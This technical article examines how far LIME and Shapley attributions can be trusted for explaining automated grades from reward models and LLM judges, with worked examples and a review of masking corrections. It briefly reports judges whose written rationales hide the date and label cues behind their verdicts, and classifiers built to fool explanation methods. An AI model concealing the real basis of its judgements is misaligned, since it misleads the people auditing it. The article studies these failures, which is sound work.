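# Reliability of LIME and Shapley explanations of automated grades given to model outputs

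## How LIME and Shapley values explain an automated grade

An automated grader is a computer system that reads a text and returns a score or a verdict. Companies that build language models use graders to compare models and to reward a model during training, when there are far too many texts for people to read. LIME and Shapley values are two general methods for explaining a single output of such a system. Both divide the graded text into units such as words or sentences, have the grader score many copies with some units removed, and use the changes in score to calculate a number for each unit. This number, called the unit's attribution, represents how much the unit contributed to the grade. Neither method needs access to the grader's internal workings, so in principle the same procedure can be used with any grader that accepts text.

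### Graders and the wish to explain them

The usual reward model, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, is a language model that reads a prompt and a response together and converts its last internal state into a single number. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, training pushes up the probability of the preferred response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$ under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

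$$P(y_c \succ y_r)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it, so a reward of zero has no meaning by itself.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or choose between two, with no training for the task. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two evaluation projects from 2023 that used GPT-4 in this way. A judge's criteria are typically implicit, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes. A checklist grader works through explicit criteria, often a list of yes/no questions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) call a language model with a rubric the default grader for open-ended work such as reports, summaries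 and medical answers. Trained scoring models, the oldest kind of grader, learn to reproduce the marks that people gave to essays, recordings or translations. Some work from measured features of a text, such as its length, instead of its words.

Generative reward models, one of the families in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), write out a judgement before giving a preference, so they are hard to tell from judges by their output alone.

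A checklist partly explains a bad grade because it records which questions failed. In one case from Asgari and colleagues, a correct security report failed three checks because it lacked things the task had never asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A judge can be prompted for its reasons, but there is evidence against relying on them. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) favoured responses that carried a recent date, and they favoured responses labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", yet their written rationales almost never mentioned either cue. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that judges preferred answers that displayed sources, and that extra length alone did not explain the preference. However, the rationales also mentioned citations in some ties, where the citations had not decided the verdict.

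Attribution methods do not rely on the grader's stated rationale. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, applied it to a text classifier rather than a grader. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME attributed its prediction for one post mainly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject.

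Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) put LIME and Shapley attributions to a more demanding use, as a training signal, in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They compute attributions for each token (a word or piece of a word) of a response that a reward model has scored, then spread the reward over the tokens accordingly while training another model. They regard the attributions as noisy estimates and use a search procedure to decide how much weight to give them.

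### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A grader may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but its behaviour near one text may be simple enough to approximate with a linear model, called the surrogate. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

A grader f scores a response with n units. A mask z is a list of n ones and zeros, where 1 means that a unit is kept and 0 that it is removed. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard software, which uses the distinct words of the text as units. For each copy of the response, the software draws a whole number s from 1 to n, with each value equally likely, then removes s of the distinct words at random. It makes about 5,000 copies by default. The average copy therefore lacks slightly more than half of the distinct words. If a response has 100 distinct words,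 only one copy in ten keeps 90 or more of them.

The next step is to turn each mask into a text. By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of the chosen words. Another setting, which according to the LIME documentation is meant for models that use word order, treats each position separately and replaces the word there with the string "UNKWORDZ". Any grader built on a language model uses word order, so the default is a poor match for most graders in use today.

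The grader then scores every copy, which accounts for most of the time and expense. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 copies, with a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Scoring is more expensive with a judge that charges for each call. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes the usual way to reduce that cost, which is to switch whole sentences or paragraphs on and off together.

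Copies close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight. For text the weight depends only on the fraction t = s/n of words removed:

$$\pi(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls off, and its default value is 0.25. A copy missing a tenth of its words then has a weight of 0.98, a copy missing half has 0.50, and an empty one has 0.0003. This weighting is only loosely "local", since a copy missing half its words still has half the influence of the original.

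Last comes the fit. Writing h(z) for the text that mask z produces, LIME looks for the linear function g that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi)=\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big[f(h(z))-g(z)\big]^2,\qquad g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

plus a penalty Ω(g) for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to cap the number of words in the explanation. The later software uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients, though Mardaoui and Garreau point out that with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words the shrinkage hardly matters. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit i. If it is 0.2, the surrogate predicts a score 0.2 higher when that unit is present.

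For linear models and small decision trees that work on word counts, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that matter. They also prove that the coefficients stabilize as the number of copies grows, but the sample size their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so it gives little assurance for a long answer and 5,000 copies. They also know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, changing only the bandwidth changes the sign of the coefficient for the word "came", which is negative near 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

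### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group among its members. For an automated grade, the units of the text are the members and the score is the winnings. The method needs a value function, v(S), which gives the score when only the units in the subset S remain. Let N be the set of all n units, so that v(N) is the grade of the full answer, and v(∅) the grade of a blank one. The Shapley value of unit i is

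$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. We add the units to a blank answer one at a time, in a random order, and record how much the score changes when we add unit i. The average of that change over all n! possible orders is $\phi_i$. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i.

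The efficiency property follows directly. In any one order, the successive changes carry the score from v(∅) to v(N), so they add up to the difference between the two. The averages must add up to the same amount:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

The attributions sum to the full score minus the blank score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this as one of four axioms that only Shapley's formula satisfies together. The other three require that interchangeable units get equal attributions, that a unit that never changes the score gets an attribution of zero, and that the attributions for the sum of two scores equal the sums of the attributions for each score (additivity). Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik point out in *llmSHAP* (2025) that these guarantees depend on the same text getting the same score every time.

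The axioms apply to any v. They guarantee that v(N) − v(∅) is divided consistently, but not that the scores of the incomplete texts mean anything.

Exact calculation requires a score for every subset, which is 1,024 scores for ten sentences and more than a million for twenty. Beyond that, people sample. One way is to draw random orders and average the changes. Another is Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that gave the SHAP family of methods its name. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the solution of a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's, with no complexity penalty and a particular set of weights. A mask that keeps k of n units receives the weight

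$$\pi(k)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

At k = 0 and k = n the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fitted function must match the blank score and the full score exactly. This constraint is the efficiency property. LIME has no such constraint, so its intercept and attributions need not add up to the grade.

LIME and Shapley weights differ most for copies that keep few or none of the answer's units. For an answer of ten units, the table compares the total weight of all copies that keep a given number of units. LIME draws each number of removals equally often, so its column shows the kernel weight for a copy of that size.

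| Units kept (of ten) | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to copies that keep only one unit as to copies that are missing only one. This is odd for a grader of written answers, because cutting one sentence still leaves an answer, but keeping only one word hardly does.

### What takes the place of a removed unit

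To grade a text with words removed, the grader needs an actual string as input. The removal rule determines that string, and therefore fixes v(S) for every subset except the full text. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found that each is defined by three choices: how it removes parts of the input, which output it examines, and how it summarises the changes. LIME and Kernel SHAP can share the first two choices and differ only in the third.

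The sentence "Boil the egg for ten minutes" can illustrate the main rules for text, with "ten minutes" as the part to remove.

- Nothing. The grader receives "Boil the egg for". This is LIME's default.
- A placeholder. The grader receives "Boil the egg for UNKWORDZ UNKWORDZ", or the same sentence with another marker. The SHAP library uses the mask symbol that belongs to the grader's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), or an ellipsis if there is none, and it can collapse a run of adjacent gaps into one marker.
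- An average or default value. Words have no average, but this rule suits scoring models that work from numerical features. Kernel SHAP usually goes one better and averages the score over values from other texts, drawn either without regard to the remaining features or in keeping with them (the marginal and the conditional value function).
- Generated text. A language model fills the gap, perhaps with "Boil the egg for a while" or "Boil the egg for six minutes".

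Covert and colleagues list other options that involve training, such as a separate model for every subset of features, or a single model trained with some features missing so that it learns to handle their absence. Someone who has to explain a grader that another team built can seldom use these options.

The choice of rule affects the explanation. A comment in the code of ferret, a library for explaining language models, warns that masking tokens and removing them give different results, and leaves the choice to the user. Generated text reads better, but it changes what the attribution measures. If the gap-filling model writes "six minutes", the score may fall because the answer is now wrong rather than because it no longer gives a time. Mindful Modeler makes the same point about swapping one place name for another, which makes the sentence plausible again but changes what the attribution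 means.

The cruder rules have a different problem because they can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the grader was trained on or normally scores. Reward models learn from whole responses, and few of those contain a string like "Boil for minutes", let alone a row of placeholders. When the score of such a copy drops, the copy may have lost information that the grader valued, which is what the user wants to measure, or the grader may be reacting to the strange text. A perturbation artefact is the part of an attribution that comes from this reaction to strange text. LIME and Shapley values cannot separate the two effects because they use only the grader's scores.

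Sarpong and Commey illustrate this problem with only two inputs. Their model is the product $f=x_1x_2$, both inputs equal 1, and the two inputs are always equal in real data. To explain the output, the method has to evaluate the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), combinations that never occur. The attributions also depend on the reference point, the input that stands for "nothing present". If the reference is (0, 0), each input receives an attribution of one half, but if it is (1, 0), the second input receives all of the attribution.

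### A two-sentence example

The reference point for a graded answer is usually a blank answer. For example, suppose someone asks how to hard-boil an egg, and a model replies, "Boil the egg for ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water." A grader scores the full reply at 0.9, the first sentence alone at 0.8 and the second alone at 0.2.

Suppose a blank reply scores 0. The two sentences can be added in either order. If the first sentence comes first, it adds 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If it comes second, it adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. The second sentence adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.9, as efficiency requires.

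Now suppose that the blank reply scores 0.6 and nothing else changes. This can happen if the grader reports the share of ten checks passed and six of them test only whether the reply avoids some fault. A blank reply passes those six and fails the other four. The first sentence now adds 0.2 when it arrives first and 0.7 when it arrives second, for an average of 0.45. The second adds 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 when it arrives first and 0.1 when it arrives second, for an average of −0.15.

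| | Blank scores 0 | Blank scores 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Second sentence | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The second sentence now appears modestly harmful instead of modestly helpful, even though the grader scores every non-empty reply exactly as before. A writer who trusted the −0.15 and cut the second sentence would lower the grade from 0.9 to 0.8.

In the formula for $\phi_i$, the blank score v(∅) appears only in the term where S is the empty set. That term has weight 0!(n − 1)!/n! = 1/n, and v(∅) is subtracted in it. So if the blank score rises by d and all other scores stay the same, every attribution falls by d/n. In the example, d is 0.6 and n is 2, so both attributions fall by 0.3. Any unit whose attribution was between 0 and d/n changes sign.

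Because all the attributions fall by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same. The first sentence is 0.6 ahead of the second in both columns, and a ranking from highest to lowest doesn't change. A ranking by absolute size may change, and shares of the total do change. The first sentence accounts for 83% of the sum in one column and 150% in the other. Splitting the text into smaller units doesn't fix this. With 200 tokens instead of two sentences, the same rise of 0.6 lowers each attribution by only 0.003, but the average attribution was only 0.0045 before the rise.

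The blank copy's score affects the attributions far more than the scores of most other altered copies. For an answer of ten units, it has a weight of 1/10 in every attribution, while the score of any particular copy with five units has a weight of 1/1,260. The altered copy that matters most is therefore the one least like a normal answer. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so the blank has no natural score, and the score a judge gives an empty page has to be measured.

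This fault affects LIME much less. If LIME's fit includes each of the four possible replies (both sentences, either one, none) once with the default weights, the attributions are 0.70 and 0.10 whether the blank scores 0 or 0.6, because the blank's weight is only 0.0003. The random sampler restores some of the blank's influence in a text this short, where it would draw the blank half the time, but with fifty units it draws the blank only once in fifty samples. LIME has no such protection from half-empty copies, which get half the weight of the full reply and are usually broken text as well.

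## Text with masked words: how models respond to inputs they never trained on

Computing exact Shapley values for an answer split into ten units requires scoring 1,024 versions of it, only one of which is the complete answer. If placeholders replace the removed words, the grader was probably trained on none of the other 1,023. People usually evaluate a grader by comparing its scores with human ratings of complete answers. A grader can do well on that test and still give masked texts scores that mean very little.

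### How masked scores determine the attributions

Suppose a grader gives an answer x the score f(x), and someone wants the Shapley values of its n units to be $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a list of numbers chosen at will. It is enough to give each masked copy the score

$$v(S)=f(x)-\sum_{i\notin S}a_i$$

The score of a copy is then the full grade minus the numbers $a_i$ chosen for the missing units. Putting unit i back raises the score by $a_i$, whichever other units are present. A Shapley value is an average of such increases, so the Shapley value of unit i is $a_i$. No real answer contains placeholders, so every real answer keeps its score.

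The same trick works on LIME, because the score above equals $f(x)-\sum a_i+\sum a_i z_i$, which is linear in the mask $z$. LIME's surrogate therefore fits it perfectly and returns the $a_i$, apart from a little shrinkage.

The two-sentence reply about boiling an egg can again serve as an example, with words replaced by placeholders instead of deleted. Graders A and B agree on every text without a placeholder.

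| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second sentence masked | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| First sentence masked | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Both masked | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of first sentence | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Attribution of second sentence | 0.15 | 0.75 |

No test on ordinary replies could tell these graders apart, yet their explanations are opposite.

The full grade does play a small part in a Shapley value. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, rearrange the formula into a weighted average of the scores with unit i minus a weighted average of the scores without it:

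$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})-\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S),\qquad w_S=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

For every unit, the complete answer appears once in the first sum, with weight 1/n, so its grade adds the same amount, f(x)/n, to every attribution. Differences between units come only from the scores of masked versions. In LIME's sampling scheme, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, every copy lacks at least one word, so the fit does not use the grade that LIME is supposed to explain.

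This argument applies only when the altered copies differ from anything the grader scores in normal use. If a user deletes whole sentences instead of masking words, some copies are ordinary short answers, and the grader's scores for those are as trustworthy as its other scores. The argument also proves only what is possible. A trained grader might still score masked text sensibly, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

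Most of the experiments concern classifiers rather than graders. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on all real data and still have drastically different Shapley values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. If an image classifier labels pictures with many random black pixels as "dog", and the explanation method removes pixels by painting them black, this quirk will strongly affect the explanation for a real picture of a dog. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) confirmed on three real datasets that a classifier can decide by race or gender while LIME and SHAP explanations make it look harmless.

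Inputs unlike the training data can make explanations wrong even when nobody intends it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, built artificial datasets with known correct explanations. Each data point had 20 numbers. In a normal point, all 20 were noisy readings of the same value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation must give those five the largest attributions. A standard outlier detector classified every dataset with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues then calculated Shapley values by the usual method, replacing removed numbers with numbers from other data points chosen at random. About a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest.

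The errors arose because random filling mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which produced outliers. When Frye and colleagues instead sampled missing numbers that were consistent with the remaining ones, the error rate fell sharply. However, Yeh and colleagues note that this method can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output, and that sampling such values may take 10 to 100 model calls for each subset. For text, it also requires a language model to fill the gaps.

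Masking remains common, partly because researchers assume that a mask is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and says this cancels the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". It accepts that grey or black patches do introduce them in images.

### Classifiers that never saw a mask

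The most detailed study of this assumption for text is Hase, Xie and Bansal's *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). It used BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that researchers often turned into text classifiers at the time.

In the simplest case, each input is a single word. BERT learns from a sentiment dictionary to label words as positive or negative, and its predictions are then explained by masking. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token. The dictionary has no such entry, so the training data don't determine how the classifier should label it. The output depends mostly on the model's starting point, the random seed and the training settings.

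When the text is a single word, its Shapley value is the word's score minus the mask's score. Suppose a classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.50. The attribution is 0.45. If another training run produces a classifier with the same score for every word in the dictionary but 0.97 for the mask, the attribution is −0.02, and "excellent" appears to count slightly against a positive label.

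Hooker and colleagues, whom Hase and colleagues cite, had already objected that a drop on masked inputs may reflect either lost information or strange text. Hase and colleagues concede that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction. If the training distribution had included the masked input, the model would have been different.

Hase and colleagues therefore base their argument on "social misalignment", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to treat a feature as evidence. An attribution that depends partly on the random seed does not mean what its readers think it means. Hase and colleagues assume that people have this expectation and offer no survey to support it. The assumption seems reasonable for automated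 grades, because someone who disputes a grade wants to know which parts of the answer earned or lost marks, not how the grader happened to treat a placeholder.

The score a grader gives a masked text is a fact about the grader, but nothing inside the grader separates how much of a score drop comes from the lost information and how much from the strangeness of the masked text. Identifying the second part as a perturbation artefact therefore requires an outside standard, such as the behaviour of a similar grader trained on masked texts.

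In a method they call Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every input to each training batch, keeping the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The results ranged from a slight gain on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of about 1.5 points on Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials. On masked texts, the method raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points. Much of the ordinary classifiers' trouble with masked text was therefore avoidable, because the remaining tokens held enough information for a better answer.

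Before this retraining, the removal rule made a considerable difference. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model on two tasks: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five rules:

- attention masking, which makes the model's internal attention layers ignore the removed tokens;
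- a mask token;
- deletion;
- a zero vector in place of the token's numerical representation;
- an average over replacements generated by a language model.

All the rules removed the same share of the text, so Hase and colleagues took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of stranger inputs. Accuracy fell least with attention masking and the mask token. Deletion, which is LIME's default, gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than attention masking, and zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token. Generated replacements were regularly more than 10 points below the best rule, but that comparison was uneven. The researchers took a majority vote over ten masked copies of each text for the other rules, but used only one copy for generation because it required so much computation.

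After Counterfactual Training, the differences between the four rules that Hase and colleagues were able to retest almost disappeared. The largest significant difference they report was 2.23 points, with 80% of the tokens removed.

The ranking of rules may not hold for current graders. BERT learned language by guessing masked words, so it had seen the mask token in pretraining. Most graders today are built on models that learn by predicting the next token and have no mask token. Attention masking also requires access to the grader's internals, which customers of a commercial grader do not have.

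### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual tests of an explanation also use masked texts. If an explanation selects a set E of important units, two common measures are

$$\text{Sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_E),\qquad \text{Comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{N\setminus E})$$

Here f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, $x_E$ is the text with only the selected units, and $x_{N\setminus E}$ is the text without them. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because f stays high when only the selected units remain, and high comprehensiveness, because f falls when they are removed. Hase and colleagues averaged sufficiency over texts that kept 5% to 50% of the tokens, and comprehensiveness over texts that lost 5% to 50%.

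Both measures are circular because they judge an explanation by the kind of score that produced it. Counterfactual Training shows how much this matters. After the retraining, the best explanations that a random search could find had worse comprehensiveness on every dataset, with the largest difference, 24.16 points, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. On SNLI, their sufficiency was 16.92 points worse. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make the measures easier to satisfy, because it is easier to find a subset of tokens that makes an unprepared model nearly certain. On SNLI, the ordinary model was on average slightly more confident about the best small subsets than about the full texts. An explanation method can therefore score well by finding masked texts on which the model goes wrong.

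LIME did not do well on these measures. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model. Their random search drew subsets of the required size, scored each one and kept the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. On comprehensiveness, LIME won seven of ten, by up to 7.49 points. The only method that consistently beat random search ran ten searches in parallel and improved each subset step by step.

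This result is weaker evidence against LIME than it looks, because the search methods optimise the quantity that the test measures, while LIME fits one additive formula to all its samples and is not optimised for the test. The result does show that LIME's ranking is a poor substitute for direct search when the goal is to find the smallest set of words that preserves a verdict.

### Missingness bias and a cheap correction

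A grader that belongs to someone else can rarely be retrained, and retraining would produce a different grader anyway. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a remedy called MCal that takes much less computation and adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model.

Their target is missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions when features are missing. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan, then changes its verdict to "healthy" after someone blacks out irrelevant parts of the picture and leaves the tumour visible. They measure the bias by counting verdicts:

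$$\text{Bias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

Class(f(x)) is the model's top choice for a complete input x, and x′ is a masked input. The two averages are the shares of complete and masked inputs assigned to each class. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. If a pass/fail grader passes 90% of complete answers but only 40% of masked ones, the bias is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

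The measured bias depends only on each class's share of the inputs. If the complete inputs are split evenly between two classes and masking flips the predicted class of every input, the shares stay equal and the measured bias is zero.

MCal works on the model's logits, the raw numbers, one for each class, that the model turns into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

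$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where W is a square table of numbers and b is a list of offsets. This is an affine transformation, that is, a linear one plus a constant. For a question with four possible answers, it has 20 numbers to learn. The training data are pairs of a complete input and a masked copy. The training adjusts W and b so that the corrected output for the masked copy assigns as much probability as possible to the model's verdict on the complete input. The loss is convex, so any minimum that the training reaches is the best correction of this form. Because the bias varies with the amount of missing input, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10%, 20% and so on.

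The tests of MCal covered three kinds of medical data. The language tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The image tests used a vision transformer, and the tests on tables of measurements used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The next table gives the bias for five of the eight datasets. "Built-in" means the model's own way of handling missing parts, such as attention masking in Llama.

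| Model and data | No correction | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| Vision, brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Vision, chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| XGBoost, breast cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal removed most of the measured bias everywhere and beat retraining on all of these datasets except the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues also found that it did not reduce accuracy, with or without missing features. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the model's outputs rather than a deep fault in how it represents its input.

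The comparison with retraining makes MCal look somewhat better than it is. The MCal figures are averages over corrections that were each specialised for one removal rate, while a single retrained model had to handle all the rates. Sridhar and colleagues report in an appendix that MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all rates.

There is less evidence that the correction improves explanations. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP rankings had better sufficiency for the corrected model than for the original, but sufficiency uses the corrected model's own scores on masked inputs. For text, the evidence is a case study with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After correction, LIME gave more importance to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), an informative symptom in the question, and less to the anatomical term "suprapubic". Sridhar and colleagues call this shift potentially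 meaningful and say medical experts need to check it.

### Whether the correction suits a grader

With MCal, LIME and SHAP explain the corrected model, but the user's grade came from the original. The two models may agree on every complete answer, but so did graders A and B above, and their attributions were opposite. Agreement on complete answers therefore does not show that the corrected attributions describe the original grader. Those attributions are only as reliable as the reasons for preferring the corrected scores on masked text, and those reasons depend on the training target.

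Each training pair uses the verdict on the complete input as the target for the masked copy, which assumes that removing words should not change the verdict. This is often plausible for a medical question, because removing half the words makes the right option harder to find but gives no reason to prefer option B to option C. For a grader, however, missing content is itself a reason for a lower grade. If a pass/fail grader correctly failed most half-empty answers, the KL measure would still show a large bias, and MCal would shift those verdicts back towards "pass".

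Hase and colleagues faced a similar objection because they also kept the original label on masked inputs. They reply that an ideal model would learn how likely each label is, given the visible words and the fact that others are missing, so it would hedge when the decisive words are masked. This defence partly covers MCal, because its loss also favours a hedged probability over a confident mistake. But a model trained this way predicts the verdict on the complete answer. If 90% of complete answers pass, its best prediction for an almost blank copy is a 90% chance of a pass, which is absurd as a grade for the copy itself.

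Either quantity can serve as v(S), but the choice changes what an attribution measures. With forecasts, it measures how much a sentence reveals about the final grade, whereas with grades, it measures how much the sentence contributes to the grade of the text the grader sees. A stock phrase that good writers happen to use could get a large attribution with forecasts and none with grades.

### One score instead of several classes

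A reward model returns a single number, so MCal's table W reduces to one multiplier α and its list b to one offset β. The corrected score is R(s) = αs + β. Shapley values are computed from differences between scores, so the offset cancels and each value is multiplied by α. The result is practically the same for LIME, since Mardaoui and Garreau prove that its coefficients are linear in the model's scores. The offset changes only the intercept. If α is positive, every sign, rank and share stays the same, so the correction does not make a misleading explanation any less misleading.

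However, the correction can change the ranking of the units when a judge chooses a grade from 1 to 5 and returns a logit for each grade, because W mixes the five logits and the conversion to probabilities is not linear. The correction cannot be applied to a judge that returns only its verdict, because it requires logits.

A single-score grader can gain more from a correction that depends on the share of units removed. Let k be the number of units kept, and let the correction for copies of that size be $R_k(s)=\alpha_k s+\beta_k$. To see its effect, let $D_i(k)$ be the average score of the copies that keep k units including unit i, minus the average score of the copies that keep k units without it. In the form of the Shapley value that Kolpaczki and colleagues use, all copies of one size with unit i have a combined weight of 1/n, and so do all copies of one size without it. Sorting the terms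 by size gives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\Big[v(N)-v(\varnothing)+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}D_i(k)\Big]$$

After the correction it becomes

$$\phi_i'=\frac{1}{n}\Big[R_n(v(N))-R_0(v(\varnothing))+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\alpha_k D_i(k)\Big]$$

The offsets $\beta_1$ to $\beta_{n-1}$ cancel because each is added to both of the averages whose difference is $D_i(k)$. The corrections to the full and blank scores remain, but they shift all the attributions by the same amount. Only the multipliers can change the differences between the units' attributions, by giving some levels of removal more influence than others.

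An artefact that depends only on the number of units removed does limited damage, even without a correction. Suppose a grader deducts 0.02 for each placeholder, wherever it stands. This raises every attribution by 0.02, so some attributions may change sign but the ranking stays the same, as with a change in the blank score.

The multipliers can have a greater effect. The answer in the table has three units, a full score of 0.9 and a blank score of 0. The correction halves the score and adds 0.4, but only for copies with one unit left.

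| Units kept | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The original Shapley values are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C. After the correction they are 0.325, 0.375 and 0.20, so B now ranks above A. The corrected values would be the same without the added 0.4. A originally ranked first mainly because it scored well alone, and the correction halved the influence of copies containing only one unit. If units keep the same order at every level of removal, no set of positive multipliers can reverse that order.

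Someone still has to choose the multipliers. MCal's loss is for classes, so a single-score grader needs a substitute, and the obvious one is to predict the full grade from the masked score by least squares. Across many answers masked to the same degree, the multiplier is then

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x')\big)}$$

If masked scores at some level of removal are unrelated to the full grades, the multiplier is zero and those copies stop affecting the differences between units. This is a sensible way to discount badly broken text, and it is based on the grader's measured behaviour, whereas LIME's weights follow a fixed formula. However, the method still uses forecasting as its target, and there are doubts about whether a grader should be forecasting anything.

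The correction also treats all copies missing the same number of words alike. Suppose one copy of the egg reply is missing "ten", another is missing "cold", and the grader gives both 0.5. It may have marked down the first because the cooking time is missing, and the second because a placeholder before "water" made the reply look like an unfinished template. The correction gives both copies the same new score because each is missing one word and they started with the same score.

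## Essay scores explained through 61 correlated writing features

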